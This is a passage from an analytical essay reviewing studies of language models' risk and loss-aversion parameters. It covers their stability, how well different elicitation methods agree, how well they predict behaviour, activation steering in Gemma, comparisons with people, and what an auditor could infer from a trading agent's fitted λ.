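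The other three models pass this test almost perfectly. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the models pass because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. Their comparison of older OpenAI models supports this. Choices were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt showed all the amounts together or asked for reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

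Other rules can produce the same stability. In stories where a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, the models chose cautiously, and rewording the story hardly changed their choices. Their choices changed more when the story left them to judge how bad the low outcome was. A model that reliably applies one rule has a kind of disposition, though not necessarily an attitude to risk.

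A network with fixed weights can't become more cautious, so a fitted parameter's stability over time depends mainly on updates. In the same token task, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A value of 9.5 counts as neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers. An update can also make the parameter impossible to measure. Claude Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls, but its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the analysis. Opus 5.5 refused a question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

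### Agreement between ways of measuring

All those versions used the same gamble. Agreement between different kinds of task is a harder test, and the results so far are mixed. Lottery lists and certainty equivalents gave different estimates of Qwen2.5-32B's curvature, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared two methods of eliciting preferences from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. In the first method, the model stated the most it would pay to play each gamble. In the second, it chose between two gambles in each of 3,000 rounds, and the gamble it chose was paired with a new random one in the next round. If the choices follow Luce's rule, each gamble should win a share of the rounds proportional to how strongly the model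 favours it.

The two methods gave visibly different maps of the model's preferences, and the map from repeated choices had finer gradations. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory reproduced the overall pattern of that map. Estimates of λ and ρ would therefore have been hard to interpret, even if their intervals had been narrow.

Yee and Koh compared λ from gambles with the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long. Economists often explain this effect partly by loss aversion, so the profile that raised λ to 3.00 should have produced a strong disposition effect. But the highest disposition ratio from any profile was 0.21, up from 0.06, compared with a human benchmark of 1.60. If the ratio is the rate of selling winners divided by the rate of selling losers, as is common, then 1 means no effect, and 0.21 means that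 the simulated investors sold losers much more readily than winners.

Yee and Koh attribute the low ratio to the models' lack of emotional attachment to their shares. A simpler explanation may be the wording of the profile, which described an investor focused on protecting capital. Selling a falling share is a reasonable way to do that.

They also report a correlation of 0.42 between λ and the disposition measure, and take it as evidence that one underlying parameter governs both. However, they calculated it across all models and profiles together. If one profile raised both measures, the correlation would be positive even if the two were unrelated among simulated investors with the same model and profile. A correlation within each profile would be better evidence.

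Methods can agree well when the question is simpler. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, and separately asked them to rank the recipients in a list. The two orderings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 for every model. A ranking only records the order of the recipients, whereas λ and ρ also have to give the right amounts.

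### Predicting conduct in other tasks

Changing the stakes is the smallest departure from the original task. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million and measured what share of that value a model would give up for certainty. The share rose from about 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had been almost perfectly stable in the token task, so stability there did not guarantee the same attitude to larger sums.

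They then put gambles into 13 realistic scenarios and eight token tasks with different beneficiaries and consequences, and compared each model's choices with those it made when it saw only numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from their number-only baselines in only one of these 21 conditions, where the model was managing a pension fund for teachers. One fund returned 5.5% a year for certain, and the other returned either 12% or 2%. All three models were more cautious than their baselines predicted. For these models, choices between bare gambles predicted behavior well in most of the scenarios, but not in the one most like a trading agent's work.

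Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than its baseline in nine of the 13 scenarios. In one printed answer about the pension fund, it noted that the riskier fund had the higher average return, then argued that a shortfall would harm retirees who couldn't make up the loss. Written explanations don't always reflect what drove a choice, but if this one did, a fitted ρ would make reasoning about pension obligations look like a general taste for caution.

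Moving from questionnaires to games changed the estimates even more. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fitted one value formula to 15 standard preference tests and to three games about shared resources. The formula weights the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and environmental outcomes. For all three language models, the weight on the partner's payoff was about equal to the weight on the model's own payoff in the tests, but close to zero in the games.

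Planning ahead can't fully explain the difference, because even in the final round of a game, with nothing left to plan for, the models took more for themselves than the tests predicted. Parameters fitted in one game did help predict choices in the others. The tests may therefore have measured how a model answers a question that is obviously about generosity, while the games measured something that carries over at least to other games.

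Predictions are more accurate when the new task resembles the original question. Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences for recipients correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their advice on which of two recipients a user should donate to, which is almost the same question. When the researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In longer agentic tasks, preferences had no detectable effect.

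Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, similarly tested fitted utilities, which correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. They asked seven models to write essays and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Urging the models to do well produced a better text in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could have improved their work.

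This result is evidence against treating fitted utilities as desires. It is weaker evidence against using λ to predict choices, such as which trades a trading agent makes, because a model can consistently choose one outcome over another without working harder to bring it about.

### Changing choices from inside the network

Zhu and colleagues also looked for activity inside Gemma that tracks its risk preference. They asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded its internal activity. They used regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted the preferences inferred from its repeated choices. This pattern is a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the network's activity while it processes a prompt. They made a second vector from the stated prices, and a third from the difference in activity between words such as "danger" and words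 such as "safety".

They tested the vectors on four classic gambles, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, and measured steerability:

steerability = average of (P(risky) with the vector added − P(risky) with it subtracted)

P(risky) is the probability of choosing the gamble, calculated from the logits for "A" and "B". Both vectors based on the model's own answers moved choices towards the gamble when added and towards the sure amount when subtracted, while the vector based on words had little effect. Zhu and colleagues show these shifts in a graph but don't state their size in the text.

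They do report statistics for a second test, in which Gemma rated the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping, from 1 to 7. The vector from repeated choices changed the ratings more than the one from stated prices. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations when they added the vectors, but about 1.3 when they subtracted them. These figures, calculated from the reported t statistics, compare the two vectors with each other and don't show how many points the ratings moved.

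Adding the vector changed the choices, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between internal activity and behaviour. It is less clear whether the vector represents an attitude to risk. The regression predicted how much the model favoured each gamble, so adding the vector may simply make a gamble sound better. This is consistent with one of the printed examples, in which Gemma, with the vector added, described stealing a cable TV connection as a "slightly more minor offense".

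The printed test prompt also lists the gamble as option A. If all the test prompts do, a vector that only made the model more likely to answer "A" would appear to encourage risk-taking. The changes in the ratings make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but swapping the labels would be an easy check.

The effects may differ in other models, or even in other parts of the same network. The smaller Gemma-2-2B always chose the gamble, so steering barely changed its choices. In the 9B model, the vectors from the two methods correlated at −0.63 in an early layer and 0.64 in the last layer examined. If both methods measured one underlying preference, it would have to take quite different forms in the early layers, or be absent from them.

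Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that internal adjustments of this kind, and also reframing the task, could change how language models divide money. Adding a vector shows that it can influence choices, but not that the model's ordinary choices depend on it. Researchers could test for that dependence by removing the corresponding activity and checking whether λ or ρ changes while the model's arithmetic stays intact.

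### Do people meet the same standard?

People don't fully meet these requirements either. Eckstein and colleagues found that people's average learning rate can differ greatly from task to task. Yee and Koh cite a correlation of only about 0.3 between people's self-reported risk aversion and the risk aversion they show in experiments. A person's risk-taking also varies by domain, so someone who gambles with money may be careful about their health.

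As with changes of wording, pointing out that human preferences also shift is a fair reply to anyone who calls a language model's preferences unreal because they shift, but it doesn't show that λ describes a property of the model. If λ doesn't describe a general trait in people, finding the same weakness in language models is a reason to doubt the parameter in both.

The comparison may even flatter the language models, because part of the disagreement in people comes from noisy measurement. If two measures are imperfect, their observed correlation is approximately:

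observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.6. Researchers can't easily remove this measurement noise by asking people hundreds more questions, because people get tired and remember their earlier answers. They can ask a language model that many questions, and any disagreement that then remains between two methods has to come from the model or the methods.

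The human figures also measure something slightly different from most of the language-model results. A correlation of 0.3 describes how consistently people who are more cautious than others on one measure are also more cautious on another. Most of the language-model results compare the size of one model's parameter across tasks. If a group of models all became more cautious in a new task but kept the same order, their original parameters could still be used to choose the most cautious model, but not to predict how much risk it would take.

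### What an auditor could say about a λ of 1.3

Suppose an auditor receives a report that a trading agent has λ = 1.3, ρ = 1 and β = 0.1, with amounts in pounds. The estimates come from 50:50 bets with gains and losses of up to £200, and the agent was tested with its current version, prompt and sampling settings. The formula fits well and predicts the agent's answers to bets left out of the fit.

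The auditor could then say that, in bets of this kind, the agent needs a possible gain of about £130 to accept an equal chance of losing £100. The formula predicts that it accepts 73% of the time if the gain is £150 and 27% of the time if the gain is £110, even though a bet with a £110 gain is still favourable on average. The auditor could also say that this version is more cautious than another whose λ is 1.0 on the same questions, if their values of ρ are similar and the intervals for λ don't overlap.

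The report has to include ρ. With λ = 1.3 and ρ = 0.5, the agent would need a gain of £169 to risk £100, so these values describe a considerably more cautious agent.

The estimate would not support a claim about much larger trades. For a gain of £1,500 against a loss of £1,000, the formula predicts that the agent accepts more than 99.9% of the time, because the difference in value grows with the stakes while β stays the same. Mikaelson and colleagues found that several recent models became more cautious as the stakes rose, so this prediction could be badly wrong.

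The auditor also couldn't tell how the agent would treat a customer's money from questions that didn't mention a customer. In the token task, Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 tokens on average at 9.60 when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same value in both cases. A customer's instruction to protect capital might also change λ, as the investor profiles did.

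A λ of 1.3 is little help in predicting when the agent will sell a falling share, how much it will borrow or how many related bets it will make at once, because the bets in the test involved none of these decisions. It also gives the auditor no reason to say that the agent fears losses, since the same choices could come from a rule in its prompt or a habit of declining bets when the choice is close.

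To say more, the auditor could run the agent in a simulated trading account with its real prompt and realistic sums. Before the test, they should write down what λ = 1.3 predicts, and afterward count how often the agent traded as predicted. If the trades don't match the predictions, the auditor should rely on the trades rather than on λ.
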